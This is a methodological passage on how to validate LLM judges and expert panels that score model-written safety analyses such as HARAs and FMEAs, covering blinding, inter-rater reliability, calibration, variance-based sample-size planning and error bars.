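If researchers want to know whether experts agree with an LLM judge, they also have to hide the judge's scores from the experts. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, did this in stages. Their benchmark has 615 questions from business school cases, and an LLM judge grades the answers with rubrics that a model derived from the instructors' solutions. To validate it, three annotators with training in grading such cases went through seven steps:

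1. Check that the question and the instructor's solution are usable.
2. Write their own rubric, before seeing the answer.
3. Read the answer and grade it with that rubric.
4. See the automated rubric and say whether it is acceptable.
5. See the judge's score and reasoning, and say whether the score is acceptable.
6. Compare the two rubrics.
7. Compare the two scores, and say which is better or whether they are equivalent.

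Writing the rubric first would be especially useful for safety documents, because an engineer who lists the hazards before opening a draft is more likely to notice a missing one.

All three annotators judged the same ten answers. The scores they gave before seeing the automated results had a Spearman correlation of 0.54 with the LLM judge's. This is moderate, since 1 means two rankings are in the same order and 0 means they are unrelated. The judge was on average 6.4 percentage points more lenient than the annotators. Its score was within ten points of an annotator's in 40% of cases, and two annotators were that close in 46.7%.

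The results after unblinding look much better. The annotators rated all the automated rubrics and 96% of the judge's scores acceptable or mainly acceptable. In 74% of comparisons, they preferred the judge's score to their own or considered the two equivalent.

The correlation measures how similarly two graders working independently rank the answers. It also reflects disagreement about what to look for, since each annotator used a different rubric. The acceptance rate measures how often a person who reads the judge's score and reasons finds the score defensible. Several scores for one answer can be defensible, so an annotator who gave 60 points may well accept a 75 that comes with a sensible explanation.

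The annotators may also have accepted some scores because the explanation was persuasive, or because objecting takes more effort. Patel and colleagues could have tested this by showing some annotators scores deliberately shifted by 20 points, with equally fluent reasons. If the annotators accepted those scores nearly as often, the 96% would mean very little. The correlation is better evidence of independent agreement, though ten answers are too few to make its exact value reliable. The acceptance rates are more relevant to a company whose engineers would review the judge's scores rather than produce their own.

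### Blind to the source or blind to the context

Raters should not know who wrote a document, but they need to know what it is for. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when a rater lacks that context. They collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a user with a specific profile.

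One of their examples is advice on getting in shape for a big event, which includes a moderate calorie deficit. It is harmless for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia. The average ratings across the three models show the same pattern:

| What the judge knew about the user | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
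| Nothing | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Low vulnerability | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Medium vulnerability | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| High vulnerability | 2.9 | 3.0 |

On this scale, 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". Without a profile, the judge rated the advice as if for an average user, so it overestimated the advice's safety for the most vulnerable people. The size of the drop is uncertain because Kempermann and colleagues did not formally validate the judge against human ratings. A profile full of risk factors may also have led the judge to give a low score. A drop is still plausible, and it occurred for all three models and both subjects.

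A HARA depends on context in much the same way. For example, most of the ASILs in Becker and colleagues' lane-centering analysis depended on whether the driver was paying attention. A rater who doesn't know whether the driver must supervise the system can't tell which rating is right, and may approve one that is too low.

Careless anonymisation can cause this problem. A vehicle's name identifies the manufacturer, but it also tells an engineer roughly how heavy and fast the vehicle is. Instead of deleting the name, researchers can replace it with a neutral description, such as "a 3.5-tonne delivery van with a top speed of 130 km/h", and give every rater the same account of the roads, the traffic and the driver's role. They can also put some of the context into the rubric. Singh and colleagues' grader never saw the input files for a task, but this did little harm because each criterion contained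 the expected value or property. Stating the expected answer works for a calculated figure, but it is much harder for a controllability rating on which two competent engineers may disagree.

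## How far safety practitioners agree with one another

Disagreement among safety engineers limits what researchers can learn by comparing an LLM judge with experts. If two experts' scores for the same HARA typically differ by 15 points, a judge whose score differs from either expert's by 15 points agrees with them no less than another expert would. If the experts' ranking of several drafts is mostly due to chance, a judge can match it only by luck.

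An assessment is reliable if different people, or the same person on another day, reach the same result, and valid if that result is right. A panel's assessment can be reliable without being valid. For example, if all five members overlook the hazard of unintended braking, they may agree perfectly about a HARA that omits it.

### Analyses written by people

Safety engineers knew that hazard ratings could be unreliable long before language models wrote hazard analyses. In *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) sought to make the ratings more reliable by making them more objective. They write that HARA has reliability and validity problems in the automotive, aviation and process industries, and that few approaches exist for overcoming them. They call ISO 26262 a major step, but its lookup table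 guarantees that engineers will agree on the ASIL only if they already agree on severity, exposure and controllability.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, studied FMEA in a British hospital setting. Two multidisciplinary teams each analysed the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers compared the teams' process maps with their own observations of practice, showed the findings to other healthcare professionals, and compared the findings with the hospital trust's incident reports.

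These checks find different faults. Observation can reveal that a team has analysed a procedure nobody follows, and a colleague from outside the team may notice a failure the team missed. Incident reports show what has gone wrong, but staff don't report everything, so a predicted failure may be real even if it isn't in the database. Most panels that score model-written analyses rely on opinion alone, without any such outside check.

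Analysts sometimes give different ratings because the work they are rating differs. *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* compared risk ratings for a whole-body radiotherapy technique across two institutions and several professions. Ratings varied by both, and the differences between institutions often corresponded to differences in how they operated. For example, if only one hospital has a second person check every dose, staff at the two hospitals should give different ratings for how easily a dosing error would be detected. The differences between professions also seemed specific to each institution, so correcting for one profession's strictness might work at one hospital but fail at the other.

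A single analyst may also be inconsistent. Carvalho and Melo's *Semi-quantitative Approach in Risk Assessment* examined consistency between raters and within one rater for methods that are popular in workplace safety but not fully studied. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (2022) examined the consistency of individual raters for STPA and two other methods. An expert panel could check this with little extra work by having each member score a few documents twice, under different codes.

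### Four evaluations of model-written analyses

Four groups of researchers have had people rate model-written safety documents without using an LLM judge:

- Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, asked ChatGPT 78 questions about possible unsafe control actions in three versions of a water heater.
- Odu, Belle and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, assessed 40 assurance cases by GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo.
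- Collier, Gruss and Abrahams (2025), in *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, collected ratings of ChatGPT 3.5's risk assessments, including FMEAs, for consumer products such as hammers and fire extinguishers.
- Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, had GPT-4o write 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios for an aircraft's wheel brakes. A loss scenario describes what could cause an unsafe action or a hazard.

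Their panels differed a good deal:

| Evaluation | Raters | Blinding | Agreement reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diemert and Weber | The two authors | None | Cohen's kappa of 0.89, after discussion |
| Odu and colleagues | Two of the authors | None described | Kendall's tau of 0.69 |
| Collier and colleagues | 13 product safety professionals | None; some comments mention "the AI" | No coefficient; standard deviations of 1.1 to 1.4 on a 5-point scale |
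| Raeisdanaei and colleagues | A group familiar with STPA, size not stated | Items in shuffled order | None |

Cohen's kappa is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Kendall's tau measures how similarly two raters rank the documents.

The kappa of 0.89, the highest in the table, measures how far two colleagues agreed after discussing their codes. Diemert and Weber first worked separately, coding every word of ChatGPT's answers as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect. They then met, discussed their codes and changed some of them before calculating kappa. They report that they had interpreted answers differently many times and resolved most of these cases in discussion. An LLM judge that scores alone cannot revise its scores in response to another rater's reasons.

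When the two raters still disagreed, they counted a word as useful if one considered it useful and the other considered it correct but not useful. If one considered it useful and the other considered it incorrect, they left it out of the results. This is a reasonable way to get a single answer, but it discards the disagreements that a safety engineer would most want to see.

Odu and colleagues measured agreement between independent ratings, which is better evidence. Their two raters scored how reasonable each assurance case was, from 1 for totally reasonable to 5 for unreasonable. The tau of 0.69 means that they ordered the cases fairly similarly, but it doesn't show whether one was stricter. The average ratings do:

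| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3.25 | 2.85 |

Both raters preferred GPT-4o, but one scored 0.45 points lower than the other on average, a larger gap than the 0.30 points between the models. If the stricter rater had scored only GPT-4o's work and the other only GPT-4 Turbo's, GPT-4 Turbo would have scored higher, 3.00 to 2.85. Having both raters score all 40 cases prevented this.

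Disagreement among the professionals in the product study is harder to judge. Collier and colleagues assigned each of them two products at random and received 24 assessments. In rating the completeness of the failure modes, the experts used every grade from "poor" (3 times) to "excellent" (4 times). Collier and colleagues take this spread as a sign of disagreement and call the reliability between raters limited. But the ratings cover five products, so part of the spread may come from ChatGPT doing better on some products than on others. One expert thought the severity numbers "seemed good" and another found the numbers "too severe and too common", but they may have been reading different tables. Separate results for the dry erase board, which had seven assessments, would have helped show how much experts disagreed about the same product.

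Collier and colleagues chose the products from a database of recalls, so they could have checked whether ChatGPT listed the recorded reasons for recall, such as hammer heads coming off. This would have let them compare the experts' opinions with evidence from outside the panel.

### A high score and a doubtful reading of the task

Diemert and Weber tested the January 2023 version of ChatGPT on a water heater and found something correct and useful in 64% of its answers, but only about 35% of the words were correct and useful. The share of incorrect words rose as the heater became more complicated. Two years later, Raeisdanaei and colleagues used the same three categories and rated 39 of GPT-4o's 50 unsafe control actions and 49 of its 50 loss scenarios correct and useful.

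The models had improved in the meantime, but the two sets of figures can't be used to measure by how much, because GPT-4o received a diagram of the system and several examples, and its raters labelled whole items instead of words. The raters may also have been more generous. The prompt listed eight hazards, including some that the STPA handbook gives as examples for other systems, such as a satellite being unable to collect scientific data. GPT-4o linked 22 of its 50 loss scenarios to hazards from other systems, and the raters labelled all 22 correct and useful. In one, a satellite communication error prevents data collection, which has nothing to do with an aircraft's wheel brakes.

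Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend these labels by arguing that a loss scenario may link directly to a hazard without an unsafe control action. That is true in STPA, but a satellite is still not part of a braking system, and their own definition of "incorrect" includes scenarios that don't pertain to the system. If all 22 were irrelevant, the share of useful scenarios would fall from 98% to 54%. The true figure is probably in between, since a hazard such as coming too close to terrain can also apply to an aircraft.

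A coefficient of agreement might not have exposed this problem, because raters could have agreed on every label even if none of them had asked whether the scenarios applied to this aircraft.

### Larger panels judging the same items

In two panels outside safety engineering, eight or nine raters all judged the same items, which makes their disagreements easier to measure. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave nine practitioners 40 multiple-choice questions about faults in building equipment, mostly for heating and cooling. Each question listed the conditions that had triggered an alarm, and the practitioners chose the best of four explanations. Hazard analysis also involves tracing a condition back to its cause, although these practitioners were not rating documents.

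On average, two members of this panel chose the same answer 55% of the time, compared with about 25% if they had guessed. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for larger panels, was 0.40. De Silva and colleagues consider this well below what trained specialists should achieve, and the panel had limited experience. None of the nine held a certificate in diagnosing such faults, and three claimed only "basic familiarity" with such work.

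The nine practitioners answered 45% of the questions correctly on average. The highest score, 67.5%, came from someone who had claimed only basic familiarity, while the four who listed the most relevant equipment averaged 41.9%. Nine people are too few to show that experience doesn't matter, but in this group self-reported experience predicted scores poorly.

All nine panel members failed to answer 12 of the questions correctly, though the specialists who wrote the underlying rules considered those questions entry-level. The leading language model answered 10 of the 12 correctly. A panel like this one might well mark down the model's correct explanations, and an LLM judge that recognised them as correct would then seem to disagree with the experts.

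Raters with more relevant expertise do not always agree closely either. De Silva and colleagues also had five domain experts rate 27 explanations by an older model, Mistral Large, from 0 to 10. Weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, was only 0.22 to 0.28 for pairs of experts. The experts wanted different amounts of detail, particularly for pumps and boilers. De Silva and colleagues attribute the low agreement mainly to one outlier and write that the other experts agreed much more closely, which is hard to reconcile with a highest pairwise kappa of 0.28. Most ratings were favourable, which may have lowered kappa, because raters have few differences to agree on when nearly every explanation scores well.

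*Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) shows how much agreement can depend on the question. Eight raters used seven criteria to score 20 model-written recipes for making materials. The paper calls the raters domain experts, though most were master's students. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which here describes the reliability of the panel's average score, not of a single rater's scores. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 or below means no measurable agreement.

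| Criterion | All eight raters | The three most confident |
|---|---|---|
| Materials are suitable | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Methods for checking the product are suitable | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| Equipment is suitable | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Predicted properties match the actual results | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Procedure is complete and well organised | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Procedure resembles the published one | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| A laboratory could carry out the procedure | −0.58 | 0.70 |
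| Overall score | 0.68 | 0.75 |

The full panel had no measurable agreement on whether a laboratory could carry out the procedure, even though the overall figure of 0.68 looks respectable. Similarly, a panel might agree on the overall quality of a draft HARA but not on whether its safety mechanisms would work.

Kim and colleagues conclude that a small, confident group judges complex aspects more consistently. But the three most confident raters were master's students from one institution. Their confidence averaged 4.47, compared with 1.90 for the least confident group, which included two PhD candidates. The confident group may have agreed about feasibility because its members had learned the same laboratory practice. A safety panel from one company could agree closely for the same reason and still differ from engineers elsewhere.

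### Why raters disagree

A low coefficient doesn't tell researchers what to do about it, because disagreement has several causes and each needs a different remedy.

Raters may assume different things about the system. In the product study, one expert objected to a severity of 5 for a drainage fault because the water could flood the house. A rater who considered only damage to the appliance might find 5 reasonable. Until the researchers decide whose losses count, neither rater is wrong. Controllability ratings similarly depend on assumptions about the driver's attention.

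Practitioners may also read the scale differently. An FMEA usually rates severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three into a risk priority number. A high detection score means that the failure is hard to detect, which is easy to get backwards, and one of Collier and colleagues' experts wanted the table to explain it. If one rater scores a failure 8, 4 and 3, its priority number is 96. A second rater who has the same opinion of the failure but reverses the detection scale would enter 8 instead of 3 and get 256.

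Diemert and Weber also found that qualifying words often led to disagreement. For example, ChatGPT wrote that the water temperature was "primarily" determined by the heater and the surrounding air, which they thought too strong because it neglected the water flowing in. ChatGPT seemed to use "no" and "unlikely" interchangeably, so a rater who takes "unlikely" literally will judge an answer differently from one who reads it as "no".

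Leniency affects scores even when raters see the same faults. When Kim and colleagues' panel checked recipes that a model had extracted from published papers, some raters ignored small inconsistencies in equipment names and others deducted points for them. The average correctness score was 4.7 out of 5, but the intraclass correlation was only 0.26.

Oversight differs from other sources of disagreement because one rater is wrong. Even a standard reference can contain oversights. When Raeisdanaei and colleagues had a model link hazards to losses in the STPA handbook's examples, it linked unnecessary radiation exposure of a non-patient to physical injury to a patient or non-patient. The handbook obviously should have included this link but didn't, so a comparison with the handbook counted the model's correct answer as an error.

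Some disagreement remains even when raters have the same facts, understand the scale and have missed nothing. The two engineers in the motorway example could agree on every fact about the cars and still choose different controllability ratings. More careful scoring would not settle the question, though better data on drivers might.

### What calibration can and cannot fix

In a calibration session, raters score a few practice documents separately, compare the results and discuss why they differ. The researchers then clarify the rubric, and the raters score the real documents on their own. Diemert and Weber's discussion, by contrast, changed the codes that went into their results.

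Calibration should help most when raters disagree because they have misread the scale. A worked example for each score can show that a detection rating of 10 means "almost impossible to detect", or that a HARA omitting unintended braking cannot score above 50. Calibration can also reveal that raters are making different assumptions, which the researchers can settle by giving everyone the same written description of the system and its users. Clear categories also help. Two coders in the product study reached a kappa of 0.75 when they sorted 114 proposed safety measures by whether each eliminated a hazard, guarded against it or warned about it.

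Differences in leniency are harder to remove. Practice scoring can bring a strict rater and a generous one closer together but probably won't eliminate the difference, so researchers still need to balance which raters score which documents. Calibration does little to prevent oversights beyond reminding raters what to look for. Several raters who each list the missing hazards before conferring will usually find more of them than a single rater can.

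If the practice documents all come from one system, raters may come to treat its style as the standard. The same could happen if the engineers who improved that system's prompts lead the session, since they may pass on their own preferences while explaining the scale.

The greater danger is that raters learn to agree on questions that are still open. Suppose five engineers score a HARA at 82, 80, 78, 75 and 40, and the fifth gave 40 because the draft omits unintended braking. If the other four lower their scores after discussion, they have learned something from the fifth. But if the fifth gives in and raises the score to 75, agreement improves just as much, while the average rises from 71 to 78 and the only warning about the missing hazard is lost.

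Researchers can avoid this by keeping the original scores, measuring agreement on them, and recording the reason for every later change. They can then report a consensus score if they need one, along with any objections raters have not withdrawn.

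## How many outputs and raters a stable average needs

When raters disagree, researchers usually average their scores. The average is stable if repeating the study with new outputs and different raters would give nearly the same result. Adding scores generally makes the average more stable, but how much depends on which outputs and raters they come from.

### Four things to repeat

Researchers who compare systems can repeat four things, and each deals with a different kind of chance:

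| What they repeat | Whose effect it reduces |
|---|---|
| The engineering task, such as a steering function as well as AEB | A task that happens to suit one system |
| The system's run | An unusually good or bad draft |
| The expert rater | One engineer's strictness, tastes and slips |
| The LLM judge's run | Random variation in the judge's scores |

Collecting more samples of one kind doesn't make up for having too few of another. For example, scoring a hundred HARAs for AEB doesn't show how good the HARAs for steering are, and having a judge score the same HARA a hundred times doesn't show how good the next HARA is.

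Running an LLM judge again is the easiest way to add ratings, but often the least useful. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulated 7,200 LLM ratings of 120 short texts in which language learners ask a professor for more time. Each combination of three models and four prompt wordings rated every text five times. Repeated runs with the same model and wording agreed almost perfectly, with a typical coefficient of 0.93. But the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74 when differences between models and wordings counted as error. Averaging five runs raised it to 0.78, while averaging one run from each of three models raised it to 0.87. Kishore chose how much models, wordings and runs varied in the simulation, so these figures illustrate the method and don't measure any real judge.

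Treating every output as independent can also overstate how precise an average is. One run of Aegis yields 20 requirements, but they all come from the same hazard analysis and tend to be good or bad together. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) measured the same effect in a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an average, was 0.44 points if every question counted as independent and 1.34 points once Miller allowed for the shared passages. If the scores of 20 requirements from one run have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, their average is only as precise as the average of about three independent requirements (20 / (1 + 19 × 0.3)).

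### A model of one score

Suppose two systems, A and B, each write several HARAs for the same AEB function, and every member of a panel scores all of them. Each score is then the sum of five parts:

- System quality is the average that the system would get over countless runs and raters. The researchers want to know how far A and B differ in this.
- Output variation is how much better or worse this HARA is than the system's usual work. Its standard deviation is *so*.
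- Rater leniency is the number of points that this rater adds to, or takes off, every HARA.
- A rater's leaning is the number of points that this rater adds for one system in particular, perhaps from a liking for long tables. Its standard deviation is *sg*.
- Residual error is everything else, such as a slip or an odd reaction to one draft. Its standard deviation is *se*.

The panel has *k* raters, who score *na* HARAs from system A and *nb* from system B. Because every rater scores both systems, each rater's leniency cancels in the difference between the systems' scores, so the formula below omits it.

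The other parts don't cancel. Averaging *n* independent values divides their variance by *n*, so output variation contributes *so*² / *na* to the variance of A's average. Residual error contributes *se*² / (*k* × *na*), because the panel gives A that many separate scores. Each rater has only one leaning towards A, however many of A's HARAs the rater reads, so leanings contribute *sg*² / *k*. The same holds for B, and the variances of independent quantities add up. The variance of the difference between the two averages is therefore

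*so*² (1/*na* + 1/*nb*) + 2 *sg*² / *k* + (*se*² / *k*) (1/*na* + 1/*nb*),

and its square root is the standard error of the difference.

The middle term contains neither *na* nor *nb*, so scoring more outputs does not shrink it. If two of three raters happen to like A's style, they will still like it in the hundredth HARA, and only a larger panel can reduce the effect of their preference. If separate panels of *k* raters scored the two systems, leniency would no longer cancel and would add a fourth term, twice the variance of leniency divided by *k*.

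### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. On a 100-point scale, let *so* be 8, *sg* be 4 and *se* be 10. Four possible studies then compare as follows:

| Raters | Outputs from A and B | Variance from outputs | Variance from leanings | Variance from residual error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 and 5 | 25.6 | 10.7 | 13.3 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 5 and 1 | 76.8 | 10.7 | 40.0 | 11.3 |
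| 3 | 20 and 20 | 6.4 | 10.7 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 5 and 5 | 25.6 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.7 |

As a rough rule, a difference has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With three raters, A would have to lead by about 14 points if each system had five outputs, and by 9 points if each had 20. The real thresholds are somewhat higher, since the rule assumes larger samples than most panels have.

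A comparison of five outputs from one system with one from another, roughly the split between Aegis and its baseline, would need a lead of about 22 points. More raters would help only a little, because even an infinitely large panel would leave a standard error of 8.8. Taking three outputs from each system would be better, because the standard error would fall from 11.3 to 8.7 and the panel would still read six HARAs.

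### How to divide a budget

A language model can write another HARA for very little money, so most of the cost is the time experts spend reading. The experts who scored recipes for Kim and colleagues took an average of 23 minutes per recipe. At that rate, the 30 scores in the first row of the table would take 11.5 hours and the 120 in the third row 46 hours, though a HARA could easily take longer to score than a recipe.

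With the same invented numbers, a budget of 120 scores gives quite different results depending on how the researchers divide it:

| Raters | Outputs per system | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 30 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 20 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 15 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 12 | 5 | 5.6 |
| 60 | 1 | 11.5 |

For *N* scores in total, the best number of raters is (*sg* / *so*) × √(*N* / 2), which here is 3.9. Two to six raters do nearly as well, so researchers don't need to know the variances precisely. They mainly need to avoid the extremes. A large panel that reads one document per system is by far the worst choice in the table.

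In the table, every rater scores every HARA, which is wasteful if the only aim is to compare the two systems. Suppose instead that each of 12 raters scores five HARAs from A and five from B, and that no two raters score the same HARA. The panel still gives 120 scores, but these cover 60 HARAs from each system, and the standard error drops to 2.9. Differences in leniency between raters still cancel because each rater scores the same number of HARAs from both systems.

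Because each HARA has only one reader, the researchers can't measure agreement, and nobody else will notice a hazard that this reader overlooks. A sensible compromise is for the whole panel to score a few HARAs from each system and then divide up the rest.

Real data also favour spreading judgments across questions and judges, though the judges were LLMs rather than engineers. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), nine LLM judges scored answers from 42 systems, each a combination of model and prompt, three times each on a scale from 0 to 5. For MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots, the best use of 120 judgments per system was 30 questions and four judges, and the best use of 1,080 was 108 questions and ten judges. In both cases each judge scored each answer only once, because repeating a score never helped as much as using that judgment on another question or judge.

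Anand also shows the practical effect of the formula's middle term. With a generic rubric and one current judge, reliability on MT-Bench stayed just below the conventional 0.8, however many questions were used. With five judges, 30 questions were enough to reach it. When Anand asked the judges which of two answers was better, their leanings almost disappeared and one judge was enough, but the order of the answers then affected the result.

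Human experts may need this protection more than LLM judges. In an older dataset of article summaries, Anand compared the variance of the raters' leanings with the variance of the real differences between systems. The ratio was 0.34 for experts and between 0.07 and 0.13 for LLM judges. These figures cover one dimension of one summarisation task, so they are weak evidence about hazard analyses, but they suggest that researchers should not assume *sg* is zero.

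Other researchers recommend many more raters per item, mostly because they want to measure the range of opinion rather than the average. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled three large sets of human ratings of conversations and comments to test how many ratings it takes to detect that a model is worse after random changes to 30% of its responses. On two of the datasets, measures of how well a model reproduces the range of human opinion often worked best with 40 to 100 raters per item. On the third, where people had rated the toxicity of comments, simple accuracy against the most common rating worked best with one rater per comment. A panel needs many engineers to read a disputed HARA if it wants to map their opinions of it, but it needs many HARAs to compare the average quality of two systems.

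The number of outputs and raters needed also depends on whether the researchers need the scores or only the ranking. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) compares speech synthesis systems for Indian languages. The order of the systems became stable with 100 to 200 raters, but small differences between neighbouring systems were still uncertain. Adding test sentences narrowed the uncertainty in the scores but barely changed the order.

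### Error bars in published evaluations

Miller complained in 2024 that most question-and-answer tests of language models came without error bars. Reporting has improved only partly since then. Anand examined 227 papers that used an LLM judge to compare systems and found that 46% reported any uncertainty. About 20% stated whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once.

Published error bars are often too narrow because they cover only one source of random variation. For example, *SHOE* (2026) asked five people to rate the similarity of each of 500 pairs of human–object interactions from 0 to 4. The ratings of one pair had a standard deviation of about 0.76, so their average has a standard error of 0.76 / √5 = 0.34. This correctly measures how much one pair's average depends on the choice of raters. For a comparison of two systems that write HARAs, the same calculation would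 omit output variation, the largest term in the first row of the invented example.

A careful researcher today would typically resample the questions to see how much a system's average moves. Anand found that the resulting intervals were between 1.3 and 2.8 times too narrow because this method ignores the choice of judge. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing similarly found that the standard errors in typical LLM evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

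Researchers also understate the uncertainty if they treat every rating as coming from a different person. In one of Pandita and colleagues' datasets, all 123 raters had judged all 350 conversations. With 5,000 resampled ratings, the difference in accuracy between the two models had a *p*-value of 0.019 when the analysis ignored who had given each rating, and 0.045 when it took the raters into account. A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models were equally accurate. Similarly, if five engineers each score 20 HARAs, an analysis that treats the 100 scores as independent will understate the uncertainty.

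Researchers can also reduce the error without more reading. If A and B both write HARAs for several functions, the researchers can subtract the scores function by function. A complicated function will probably lower both scores, so its difficulty largely cancels out in the subtraction. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with 164 programming problems, of which each model solves about half. To be distinguishable, two models have to differ by 11 percentage points if the analysis compares only their overall averages, and by 8 points if it compares them problem by problem. Also averaging repeated attempts at each problem lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

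In a simplified case with right-or-wrong answers and questions of every difficulty, Miller calculates that two attempts at each question instead of one remove a third of the variance in the average score, and four remove half. Unlimited attempts would remove no more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

### The reliability of one rater and of a panel

A standard error is in points. Many panels report reliability instead, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the outputs. If *r* is the reliability of one rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters:

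*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

A single-rater reliability of 0.40 becomes 0.67 with three raters and 0.80 with six. After that the gains are small, and reaching 0.90 takes 14 raters. These figures come from the Spearman-Brown formula, which assumes that the additional raters are as good as the first and that their errors are independent.

Researchers can also use the formula to plan a panel. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark in which people rate drawings made by language models, set a target reliability of 0.75. That requires 3 × (1 − *r*) / *r* raters, rounded up, or five if *r* is 0.40. The researchers estimated *r* from a pilot with 30 drawings. Because a pilot that small is imprecise, they planned for the low end of the estimate and collected 12 ratings per drawing on each question. For creativity, they expected a reliability of 0.85, or 0.76 if the pilot had overestimated *r*.

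The usual way to estimate reliability from a panel's scores is an intraclass correlation (ICC). A single-rater ICC describes how well one typical rater's scores distinguish the outputs, and an average-rater ICC describes how well the panel's average does. For system A's HARAs in the invented example, the real differences have a variance of 64 and the residual error has a variance of 100, so the single-rater ICC is 64 / (64 + 100) = 0.39. Averaging three raters divides the error variance by three, so the average-rater ICC is 0.66.

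Both figures are correct, but they are easy to confuse, and an average-rater ICC rises with the size of the panel even if its members agree no better. Kim and colleagues reported average-rater values for a panel of eight and for its three most confident members. Converting them with the Spearman-Brown formula changes the picture a good deal:

| Criterion | Average of eight | One of the eight | Average of three | One of the three |
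|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials are suitable | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Overall score | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

On the choice of materials, a single member of the panel of eight is about as reliable as a single member of the confident three, although the eight seem to agree better as a group (0.80 against 0.61). On the overall score, one of the confident three is more than twice as reliable as a typical member of the full panel, but the three look only slightly better as a group. None of these values is precise, because they come from only 20 recipes.

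An ICC can also measure either consistency or absolute agreement. Consistency ignores differences in leniency, so two raters who always differ by exactly 15 points are perfectly consistent, while absolute agreement counts the 15 points as error. If leniency in the example had a standard deviation of 9 points across raters, the absolute single-rater ICC would be 64 / (64 + 81 + 100) = 0.26 instead of 0.39. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) reports the gap between the two ICCs as a separate quantity. Consistency is enough to compare systems scored by the same raters, but absolute agreement matters if different raters score different systems or if a company accepts only HARAs above 70 points.

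A low ICC can result from similar documents as well as from careless raters. If A's HARAs were more alike, with a standard deviation of 4 instead of 8, the single-rater ICC would fall from 0.39 to 0.14 even though the raters were just as accurate. It therefore helps to report the standard error alongside the ICC.

### What averaging cannot fix

Averaging reduces errors that vary from one score to the next, but not errors that all raters share. If every rater gives a HARA 5 extra points for neat tables, the average of a hundred raters is still 5 points too high, and its narrow error bar makes it look more trustworthy than it is.

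Kishore built such a bias into the simulated LLM ratings by rewarding long texts. The average over three models and four prompts had a reliability of 0.93, and its correlation with the average of three simulated human raters was 0.88. The bias was not visible in either figure. Kishore found it only by checking whether the gap between LLM and human scores grew with length. The gap grew by 0.23 points on a scale from 0 to 5 for each standard deviation of length. This check relied on human raters who did not share the bias.

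Anand's analysis of the article summaries shows that LLM judges can produce a ranking that is almost perfectly reproducible but still differs noticeably from the experts'. Going from ten articles and one judge to 50 articles and nine judges raised the reliability of the scores from 0.71 to 0.96. Agreement with the ranking by three experts, measured by Kendall's tau, rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

An average over one task also can't represent a whole field. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each system's quality varies across vehicle functions with a standard deviation of 6. If three raters score five HARAs from each system, all for AEB, this variation raises the standard error of a general comparison from 7.0 to 11.0. If each system instead writes one HARA for each of five functions, the standard error is 8.0, and the panel reads the same number of documents. For this reason, *Exploring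 LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats both the tasks and the raters in a writing test as samples from larger sets.

Adding more tasks helps only if an average over them is meaningful. A HARA, a test plan and an assurance case serve different purposes, and a system that is good at one may be poor at another. Diemert, Viger and colleagues (2025) object to uniform scoring in the title of their position paper, *One-size-fits-all evaluation of LLMs for safety assurance considered harmful*, which Yu and colleagues cite. Reporting results separately for each kind of document avoids at least the crudest form of the problem.

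Even within one document, errors that lose the same number of points can differ greatly in severity. In *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) ask whether omitting an event from a fault tree is worse than connecting events with the wrong logic. They argue that an error's severity depends on where it occurs as well as on its type.

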